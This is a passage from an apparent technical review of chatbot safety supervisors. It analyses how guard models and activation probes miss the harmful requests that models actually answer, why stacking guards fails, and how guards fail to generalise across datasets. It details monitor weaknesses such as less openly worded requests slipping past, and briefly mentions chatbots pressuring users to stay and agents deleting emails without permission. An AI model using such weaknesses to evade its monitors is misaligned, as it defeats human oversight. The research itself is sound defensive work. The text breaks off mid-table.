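Even experts can disagree about the quality of a reply. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, was only 0.27 overall. It ranged from 0.09 for how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits to 0.30 for active listening. Average disagreement was greatest for replies that risked reinforcing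 hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts.

These coefficients make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was. If most replies are of similar quality, there is little real variation for the raters to agree on, and the typical deviation from the average rating was only about half a point. Still, some differences were clearly matters of principle. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for limits, because hardly any reminded the user that the reply came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough that a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those ratings produces a 3 that represents neither view.

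Disagreement limits how accurate any supervisor can appear. Suppose that a share *p* of competent people would call a reply unsafe, and that the test uses the label of one of them, chosen at random. Two such people agree with probability

*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

and a supervisor that always sides with the majority matches the label with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If *p* is 80%, two people agree 68% of the time and the best possible supervisor scores 80%.

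For a whole test set, the highest achievable accuracy lies between the average agreement *A* and

(1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

If two people agree on 75% of cases, roughly the rate among OpenAI's clinicians, the highest score a supervisor can expect when tested against one person's judgements is between 75% and 85%. The limit is 75% if people split evenly on some cases and are unanimous on the rest, and 85% if they disagree equally often on every case. A supervisor that scores 80% on such a test may have little room left to improve.

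A supervisor can score higher if annotators first settle their differences. In *When Patients Cut In*, two annotators initially agreed on 55 of 60 cases and settled the rest through discussion. The language model judge matched the agreed labels on 58 of the 60. This doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than the annotators, because their discussion had removed the disagreement from the labels.

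Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, even when both came from the same family.

An operator can make a disputed case easier to judge by writing a rule. For example, a supervisor can check a single message against the rule "Every reply about suicide must mention that it comes from an AI." But the operator has to choose between the two psychiatrists' standards, and a supervisor that follows the rule perfectly will still be wrong according to the other psychiatrist.

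## Whether a supervisor catches what the supervised model misses

A supervised model refuses many harmful requests by itself, so it changes very little if the supervisor flags them too. The supervisor helps only when it flags a request that the model would have answered wrongly. Its value therefore depends on its recall on those requests, which can be much lower than its recall on harmful requests in general.

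Suppose a model answers 10% of the harmful requests it receives, and a supervisor has 90% recall on harmful requests overall. If the two make mistakes independently, the supervisor also catches 90% of the requests that the model answers, and only 1% of harmful requests get through. But the same requests may be difficult for both. If the supervisor catches only 40% of the requests that the model answers, 6% get through. Here is the second case for 1,000 harmful requests:

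| | Supervisor flags | Supervisor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Model would answer | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The supervisor's overall recall is still 90%, because nine in ten of the requests are ones the model would refuse. In general,

share that gets through = *a*(1 − *R*) + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *R*(1 − *R*)),

where *a* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, *R* is the supervisor's overall recall, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. With the numbers above, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of 0.56 gives the 6% in the table. With a correlation of 1, all 10% get through, and a supervisor with 90% recall achieves nothing.

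Overlap also means that false alarms do less damage, because a supervisor that flags a harmless request leaves the user no worse off if the model would have refused it anyway.

This problem mainly affects supervisors that developers test on users' requests. SHIELD's recall of 59% does measure how well it catches chatbots' mistakes, because chatbots wrote the bad replies in its trial.

### Recall on the requests a model answers

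Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the difference for seven supervisors and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, sampled eight replies to each, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. When the requests were in their original wording, the model answered 60 of the 647 (9.3%), close to the 10% in the example.

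Karne also tested versions of each request that asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the harm. The table below covers the versions that stated it least openly. The model refused 307 of these and answered 340. Each supervisor's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Supervisor | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
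|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |

The first three and Llama Guard 3 read text, while the other three read the supervised model's activations. Latent Guard compares these activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless requests. The attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight.

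All seven supervisors caught refused requests more often than answered ones, and an operator relying on the usual measures would have chosen the wrong supervisor. The attention probe has the highest recall on refused requests and a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard (0.92 against 0.86). But of the requests the supervised model answers, it catches fewer than half as many as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

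Even gpt-oss-safeguard has this problem. For the moderately open versions, it caught 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Its verdicts were also unstable because its scores cluster so close to the maximum. Between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

Karne attributes much of the gap to the model and its supervisors all relying partly on how openly a request states the harm. Karne also tested whether the less open requests were simply milder, in which case the model was right to answer them and the supervisor was right to pass them. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests. Of the 344 requests that the model had refused in the most open wording but answered in a less open one, both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297. Two people checked 200 of the answers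 and rated nearly all of them harmful.

In ordinary use, a smaller share of harmful requests would get through than these figures imply, because a user who asks once gets one reply, not eight, and the model may refuse most of the time. All seven supervisors judged only the request. A supervisor that reads the draft reply, which Karne didn't test, has more to go on, since harmful help can be easy to recognise even when the request for it was not.

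The gap also depends on the supervised model. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, which answered more of the requests, the ratios for the four text-reading supervisors ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. The supervisors' verdicts hadn't changed, because they read the same requests. A developer therefore can't publish a supervisor's added value as a fixed figure alongside its recall.

### Adding a second supervisor

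Operators often run several supervisors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven supervisors on the 344 requests described above. The best single supervisor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the requests.

When each supervisor kept its own threshold and the system flagged any request that either one flagged, the best pair missed only 108, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to allow the same rate, it missed 116 by itself. When each pair had to keep its combined false-positive rate to 1%, the best pair missed 163, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two supervisors' scores beat gpt-oss-safeguard for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. All seven combined missed 184.

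Stacking seems to fail only partly for the reason Karne gives, that the supervisors miss the same kind of requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was usually small. If the best pair's mistakes had been independent, it would have missed 149 requests instead of 163, hardly better than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. The shared limit on false alarms mattered more. Two supervisors that are together allowed to flag only 1% of harmless messages each need a stricter threshold, so each catches less than it would alone.

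### Retraining a guard

Retraining worked better than stacking. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The supervised model answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded least openly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the guard again flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

| Added training data | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless requests | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words |
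|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with the two additions below | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guard that reached 98% in the third row had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, so it also flagged many harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to its training data mostly fixed this, and recall was still 89%.

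The last column shows that the retrained guard still wrongly flagged more harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "how do I kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The untouched guard flagged 0.4% of these questions and the retrained one 9.4%. Karne roughly halved the retrained guard's rate by adding harmless training requests that contain alarming words and a penalty for moving away from the original guard's verdicts on harmless text. These changes also made the guard worse at recognising harmful requests that come with a persuasive justification. Its recall on an unseen set of these requests fell from 36% to 23%, though the untouched guard caught only 8%.

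The rise from 24% to 89% also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the test requests came from the same benchmarks as the training requests and the same process had reworded both. On 24 other sets of harmful requests, average recall rose from 44% to 55%.

### Judging the request or copying the refusal

A supervisor that reads activations can share the supervised model's mistakes more directly. Before a model starts its reply, its activations may already reflect whether it will refuse. A probe trained to detect harm could learn to detect this upcoming refusal instead of harm in the request. It would then flag only the requests the model was about to refuse and miss any harmful ones it was about to answer.

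Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using 15 open models and 38 activation readers. The readers were versions of Latent Guard and simple probes with different training data. Some read the activations at the last token of the user's message, and others at the last token before the reply.

To separate the two signals, the team looked at requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. Let *π*_AB be the chance that A's reader gives a higher score to a request that A refused than to one that A answered, and let *π*_BA be the same for B. Then

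*Π* = *π*_AB + *π*_BA − 1.

If both readers judge only the request and score it identically, their scores can't track both models. A *π*_AB of 0.7 then means *π*_BA is 0.3, and *Π* is zero. If each reader tracks its own model and both values are 0.7, *Π* is 0.4. For comparison, a score that measures only how likely the model is to open its reply with a refusal has a *Π* of about 0.45.

Latent Guard had a *Π* of 0.04 at the end of the user's message and 0.23 just before the reply. The early reading was therefore mostly a judgement of the request, while the late reading followed the model's plan.

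The team then measured detection on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them with misleading wording. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful requests and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. With its threshold set to produce as many false alarms as the models did, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests from the early reading and 44% from the late one. Only the late reading caught more than the models refused, and it largely reproduced their refusals, whereas the early reading was more independent of them.

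The gap between 44% and 32% overstates the benefit of the late reading. Both figures are medians over the 15 models, and the typical gain within a single model was only 7.4 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues also identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases, which missed refusals worded differently. When they audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the requests that the late reading seemed to catch had therefore probably received a safe reply already. But the late reading also flagged some requests that the models answered in full, so part of the gain is real.

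A supervisor that reads the model's plan also flags harmless requests that the model refuses. For example, Qwen3-8B at first declined the request "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination", and Latent Guard flagged it from the late reading but not from the early one.

Better training improved the early readings. Probes trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests caught 32% to 36%, but classifiers given only the text of the same requests caught 33% to 35%. Access to the model's activations barely improved overall detection. The probes were simple and finished before the reply began, so the result doesn't cover probes like Anthropic's, which keep running while the model writes.

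### Separating a guard's refusals from the model's

When a system with a guard refuses a request, either the guard blocked it or the model declined it. Published results often add the two and credit the guard with the total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This is easy because a guard that blocks a request sends a fixed message in place of the model's reply, and anyone with the stored replies can count these messages.

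They ran one guard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test. The guard's share of the refusals depended on how much of the request it could read:

| What the guard could read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The request as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| A plainer version that only the testers had | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

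The third setting can't occur in real use, but Zhang and colleagues found released test software that uses it by default. A developer who relied on such a test could greatly overestimate what the guard does.

The guard's share of refusals still overstates what it adds, because the guard acts first and gets credit for requests the model would have refused anyway. In the example at the start of this section, the guard would flag 900 requests and the model would refuse another 40. The guard's share would be 96%, although it would prevent only 40 of the 100 harmful answers the model would have given without it.

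Measuring what a guard adds requires also testing the model without it. In one comparison, Pixtral 12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests without a guard and 2% with a guard that could read the whole input. Two other guards couldn't read the part of the input containing the request, and with them the rates were 59% and 61%. Another model gave harmful answers to only 6% of the same requests without a guard, so even a perfect guard could have lowered that rate by at most six percentage points.

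### The case for a separate supervisor

The Pixtral result is the strongest evidence for separate supervisors. A company that builds a chatbot on a model with weak safety training can gain a lot from someone else's well-trained guard, even if that guard would add little to a better model. In Karne's tests, the best guard stopped 191 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded less openly. For Qwen3-32B, which was more willing to answer, it stopped 275 of 470.

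Training a supervisor on separate data can also help. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, which can't copy the supervised model's plan because it doesn't see it. At the same false-alarm rate as the models' own refusals, it caught 39.5% of the harmful requests, while the refusals caught 32%. It did clearly better than the model's own refusals for nine of the 15 models and clearly worse for two.

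This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that the same guard, Llama Guard 3, caught only 4% of answered requests. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Karne allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless messages. Mishra and colleagues allowed about 4.5% on a more difficult set, and at that setting the guard caught 19% of the requests that the models had answered. When Karne raised the limit to 5%, it caught about 15% of the 344 requests. Both studies suggest that the guard misses at least four in five of the requests where it is most needed, unless the operator accepts many more false alarms.

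A more capable supervisor does better with similar rules. Karne gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy modelled on Llama Guard's categories, and it caught 55% of the answered requests. But it has about 15 times as many parameters as Llama Guard 3, and running a supervisor of that size on every message takes a lot of compute. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that fast filters can always be enough. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some specially constructed models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles can't be solved quickly, which still appears to be true after the AI discoveries of late 2026.

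Being able to change a supervisor's rules matters most where the supervised model has no relevant safety training. Models learn to refuse requests for weapons, but a companion model that pleads with a user not to leave may be doing what its developer trained it to do. A rule against pleading gives the supervisor a different goal, so there is less reason to expect the two models to make the same mistakes.

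In its trial, SHIELD ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was also one of the five chatbots it supervised. SHIELD caught six of Scout's ten bad replies and 32 of the 54 from the other four chatbots, which is almost the same rate. Ten replies are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a model can recognise its own bad replies when it has a definition to check them against.

An operator can use Karne's method to measure what a supervisor adds, but finding enough mistakes is difficult. Only 60 of Karne's 647 requests were answered in their original wording, and with 60 cases, a measured recall of 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

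The less often a model fails, the harder it is to measure how many of its failures a supervisor catches. Claude Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to 1.4% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, so an operator would need about 7,000 such messages to collect 100 failures. Even a perfect supervisor could lower that rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

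## How supervisors fare on unfamiliar subjects and datasets

Karne's retrained guard improved much more on requests from the same benchmarks as its training data than on other sets of harmful requests. The smaller gain is a better estimate of what an operator would see, because chatbot users don't write like the samples in any one benchmark.

### What generalisation means

A supervisor generalises well if its error rates stay about the same on conversations from a source it was not built on. If *R*(*τ*) is its recall at threshold *τ* and *F*(*τ*) is its false-positive rate, the changes to measure are

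Δ*R* = *R*_new(*τ*) − *R*_old(*τ*) and Δ*F* = *F*_new(*τ*) − *F*_old(*τ*).

Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of the clingy replies on the companion app it was built for and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. On another app, whose chatbot uses more slang, it catches 55% and wrongly flags 9%, so recall drops by 25 percentage points and the false-positive rate rises by 4. The threshold for flagging a reply is the same on both apps because an operator has to choose it before seeing the new conversations.

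Developers more often report accuracy on a random held-out split. They train on perhaps four fifths of their labelled conversations and test on the rest. Both parts come from the same users and annotators, so the test gives little evidence of how well the supervisor would work in a different app.

AUROC can also hide the problem, because it measures only whether bad cases score above good ones. If every score on the new app were two points lower, AUROC would stay the same, but a plea that used to score 3 would now score 1 and fall below a threshold of 2.2. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of good ranking with a bad threshold. On a dataset of chatbot replies, ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, scored 91 out of 100 on a ranking measure similar to AUROC. At the standard threshold, a probability of 0.5, its F1 score was only 26 because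 it missed most of the unsafe replies.

A supervisor is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% probability of being bad are bad. It can lose calibration when the share of bad cases changes, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Suppose it was calibrated on data in which half the cases were bad. A score of 90% was then nine times as common among bad cases as among good ones. If that ratio holds on an app where only 1% of cases are bad, the odds that a case with that score is bad are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

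### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing comes closer to measuring generalisation. A developer with several datasets trains the supervisor on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until each has been the test set once.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared ordinary random splits with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 18 datasets containing 105,000 samples. The samples included harmful requests, attempts to manipulate a model, and harmless text such as business emails. The supervisor was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its AUROC fell 8.4 points, from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models Fomin compared this way, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to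 16.5 points.

The 0.912 combines scores from separately trained probes, which may not share a scale, so part of the drop could come from combining them. The accuracy figures avoid that problem. Six of the datasets had official test sets, which allowed a comparison between a probe that had trained on the same source and one that had not:

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
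|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

On Enron, which contains only harmless emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On Mosscap, which contains only malicious messages, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

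The size of the drop is hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. On another dataset, a probe on Llama caught 99% of the malicious samples, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 points on unfamiliar data.

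Most of Fomin's malicious samples are deliberate attacks, so the figures may not apply to ordinary conversations. The lesson about testing should still apply, because a random split of companion-app chats would also put the same users and annotators in both the training and test sets.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A dataset tests how well a supervisor generalises only if the supervisor wasn't trained on it. Many guard developers don't publish their training data, and a guard trained on a benchmark's questions may do well on them even if it can't handle similar ones.

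Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points. A small drop doesn't by itself show that a guard model is good, since one that did poorly on both sets would also have a small drop.

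Young suspects contamination, but the new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. Many presented a harmful request as business or research, which may be harder to recognise. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts that closely match the public ones in subject and style.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which a small detector called ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on 200 unseen prompts. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. However, Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught none of the plainly harmful requests. Its developers had built it to detect attempts to hijack a model's instructions, not harmful requests in general. The zero may therefore have more to do with what they counted as a bad prompt than with memorisation.

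### One design, three training sets

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because the researchers trained the same guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The datasets are ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, and Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, which are general safety datasets. The guard, LR-Guard, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that compares a harmless and a harmful interpretation of each request without writing them out.

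Each cell below gives the F1 score, followed by recall and the false-positive rate. The F1 scores are averages over three training runs and the other figures come from one run.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 (90%, 16%) | 82.9 (88%, 18%) | 70.4 (86%, 4%) |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 (94%, 40%) | 88.9 (87%, 6%) | 69.3 (91%, 5%) |
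| ToxicChat | 79.4 (72%, 12%) | 73.8 (63%, 7%) | 83.7 (85%, 1%) |

On each test set, the guard gets its highest F1 score when it was trained on the same dataset. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, the version trained on that dataset scores about 84 and the other two about 70. The other two catch slightly more of the harmful messages, but they score lower because they also flag more harmless ones.

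The difference comes from how often each version wrongly flags safe messages, which is 1.4% of the time for the version trained on ToxicChat, 4.4% for the Aegis version and 5.3% for the WildGuardMix version. Only about 7% of ToxicChat's messages are unsafe, so the extra false positives lower precision from 83% to 60% for the Aegis version and 57% for the WildGuardMix version. If half the messages were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, all three versions would have F1 scores between 90 and 92.

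The Aegis version generalises to ToxicChat rather well by the definition above. Its recall is four points lower than on Aegis, and its false-positive rate drops from 16% to 4%. Its F1 score still falls by almost 18 points, mainly because unsafe messages are much rarer in ToxicChat.

More seriously, the version trained on ToxicChat catches only 63% of the unsafe prompts in WildGuardMix, while the version trained on WildGuardMix catches 87% with about the same false-positive rate. Changing the threshold couldn't close that gap, because catching more unsafe prompts would also raise the false-positive rate.

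### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Some of the false alarms on ToxicChat may occur because the two datasets define "unsafe" differently. A rude message that Aegis's annotators would have marked as unsafe might count as acceptable in ToxicChat. A guard trained on Aegis would then flag the message, as it was trained to do, and the flag would be scored as an error.

Harsh and colleagues' comparison of 14 guard models illustrates how much measured performance can depend on the definition of "unsafe". Most of their samples have an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1, and they counted those above 0.5 as unsafe. They also tried other cut-offs, which changed the labels but not the guards' verdicts. Qwen Guard had a recall of 71% and a precision of 97% with a cut-off of 0.3, and a recall of 92% and a precision of 34% with a cut-off of 0.7. It had the highest recall of the 14 at every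 cut-off, so rankings may depend less on the definition than the figures do.

Annotators can also differ about what they are labelling. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that some marked exchanges as unsafe because the user had behaved harmfully, even though the chatbot's reply was safe. A supervisor trained on such labels would wrongly mark many safe replies as unsafe in a dataset whose labels cover only the reply.

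Relabelling every dataset according to the same definitions can test whether labels are the whole problem. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 samples from nine datasets in this way. The resulting dataset, GuardZoo, has 15 categories of harm, and 35% of its unsafe samples belong to more than one. Three language models labelled every sample, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The other 62% of the labels are based only on the models' agreement.

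Mo and colleagues then fine-tuned several guards on seven of the sources and held back ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset:

| Guard | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6% | 83.9% |

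Part of the fall in F1 again comes from a lower base rate of unsafe samples. The published scores imply that 15% to 24% of the held-out samples are unsafe, compared with more than half of the familiar ones. But they also imply that Qwen3Guard's recall fell from at least 83% to at most 36%, which a change in the base rate can't explain. Differences in labelling can't explain much of it either, since all the samples follow the same definitions.

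None of these studies measures how much of the gap comes from labels, but they suggest the share varies a lot. Labels could plausibly account for most of LR-Guard's extra false alarms on ToxicChat, but guards also lose the ability to recognise harm when its setting or style changes.

### Unfamiliar subjects

A guard that is reliable on one subject can be nearly useless on another. These are recall figures for five of the 14 guards that Harsh and colleagues compared:

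| Guard | Violence | Suicide and self-harm | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 99% | 99% | 43% | 68% |
| Qwen Guard | 98% | 98% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81% | 82% | 12% | 21% |
| EthicalEye | 19% | 42% | 92% | 44% |
| MetaHateBERT | 4% | 5% | 21% | 9% |

EthicalEye, a small text classifier, had the best results of any guard on swearing but missed four in five of the violent samples. A specialist can also do badly on its own subject. MetaHateBERT's developers built it to detect hate speech, but it caught only 20% of the hate speech in this test.

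Subject and source are hard to separate, though. All the samples about suicide and self-harm come from BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled, while most of those with profanity or threats come from web text with automatic labels. Llama Guard 4 caught 63% of the unsafe samples from BeaverTails and 22% of those from the web text. The apparent weakness on threats may partly be a weakness on web text, or a disagreement with its labels.

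Mo and colleagues argue that a single guard for all subjects suffers from interference, where learning to separate safe from unsafe on one subject makes it worse at another. What counts as unsafe differs between subjects. An AI agent that deletes emails without permission, for example, has done something unsafe without writing anything offensive. To test for interference, they trained separate small guards, or experts, for five groups of categories and compared them with single guards trained on everything. In the table below, the experts have 0.6 billion parameters, and the figures are F1 scores averaged over the categories in each group.

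| Group | Small expert | Single guard, same size | Single guard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by AI agents | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cyberattacks, copyright and secrets | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Physical harm, self-harm and crises | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Hate, misinformation and sexual content | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Interference seems to be a problem for agents' actions, where the small expert beats even the largest single guard by 11 points. It is much less clear elsewhere. On hate, misinformation and sexual content, the largest single guard beats both the small expert and an expert of its own size, which scored 71.8. Learning several related subjects together may help there.

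Their alternative, RouteGuard, puts a router in front of the five experts. The router either selects experts to examine the conversation or passes it as safe without consulting any. This barely helped on familiar sources, where the average F1 score across categories was 71.0, compared with 70.5 for the best single guard. On the held-out sources, RouteGuard was better than Llama Guard 3 at identifying the kind of harm, with a pooled F1 score of 53 against 46, but their F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe were almost identical (66.3 and 66.1).

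This design lets a developer add a subject without retraining everything. None of GuardZoo's 15 categories is specifically about a chatbot manipulating its user, so a companion app would need a new expert to detect when the chatbot pressures users to stay as they say goodbye. The developer would train that expert and update the router, leaving the existing experts unchanged. Mo and colleagues updated their router using a 20% sample of the data from all subjects. When they instead trained single guards on one new subject after another, the guards became worse at identifying categories of harm.

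Training a supervisor on data from one source may not help it much on others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding safety policies from one benchmark's training set raised its guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but hardly changed its scores on two others.

### Shortcuts

The leading explanation for these failures is that supervisors learn shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label in the training data but don't make a case harmful. If every harmless example in a dataset is a business email, a supervisor can do well on it by learning to recognise emails.

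In Fomin's collection, recognising a sample's dataset often reveals its label, because five of the 17 datasets in the leave-one-out test contain only harmless samples and six contain only malicious ones. A simple classifier could identify a sample's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down into features that are easier to interpret and trained a probe on those. Each feature *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ in the full probe and a weight *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset *i* is missing from the training data. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio between them:

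*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ).

A retention near 100% means that a feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. One feature that seemed to separate malicious from harmless samples well had a retention of 3%, so nearly all of its weight depended on a single dataset. Fomin classed 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) as shortcuts because their retention was below 50%. That share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. A feature with low retention isn't necessarily misleading, since it could be a real sign of a harm that only one dataset covers.

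Removing the 14 features changed the probe's AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training samples more weight, also failed to close it. The directions in the activations that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing the dataset directions can damage the harm directions.

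The evidence is stronger for the shortcut of treating refusals as safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two widely used training sets for guards that judge replies. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 replies to harmful prompts contain a refusal, and none is labelled harmful. In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. The imbalance probably arises because developers often generate the safe replies with well-behaved models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones with less restricted models.

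A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a reply is safe, even though a reply can contain both a refusal and something harmful. For instance, a chatbot might say it can't diagnose a user's illness and then recommend a dangerous dose of a drug. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on these two sets were much more likely to miss harm that accompanied a refusal than guards trained on Aegis 2.0. Its developers had added 5,200 safe replies with more variety, including some that explain a danger or offer a different kind of help.

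That comparison alone doesn't prove that the training data is responsible, because the guards differ in other ways. But Feng and colleagues identified a small set of internal components associated with the habit. Suppressing them removed about 79% of the failures caused by refusal wording at the start of a reply, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Fomin's probe had no comparable set of components whose removal made it generalise better.

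### Making every token count

Lek and colleagues attribute guards' reliance on shortcuts to how developers train them. An ordinary guard only has to get its one-word verdict right, so it can rely on whichever phrase best separates the training examples. The team's guard, LLaDA-Guard, has to account for the whole text.

LLaDA-Guard builds on a language model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides some of the words in a reply and measures how well it can predict them, first on the assumption that the reply is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

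*s* = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

Suppose the reply is "Please don't leave". Assuming it is unsafe, the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5. Assuming it is safe, the model gives them 0.01, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios are 2, 1 and 5, which multiply to 10, so *s* is log 10, or about 2.3. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the probability that this one is unsafe is 10/11, or about 91%. In practice, the model hides about 15% of the tokens at a time and averages over three random selections.

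If the probabilities were perfect, this score would differ from an ordinary guard's only by a constant that depends on the base rate. Any advantage must therefore come from what the model learns in training, when it has to both predict the text and separate the two labels.

Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 and tested it on other datasets. Here it is beside three established guards:

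| Guard | Average F1, six datasets | Calibration error, seven datasets | Harmless but alarming prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 8.8 | 88% |
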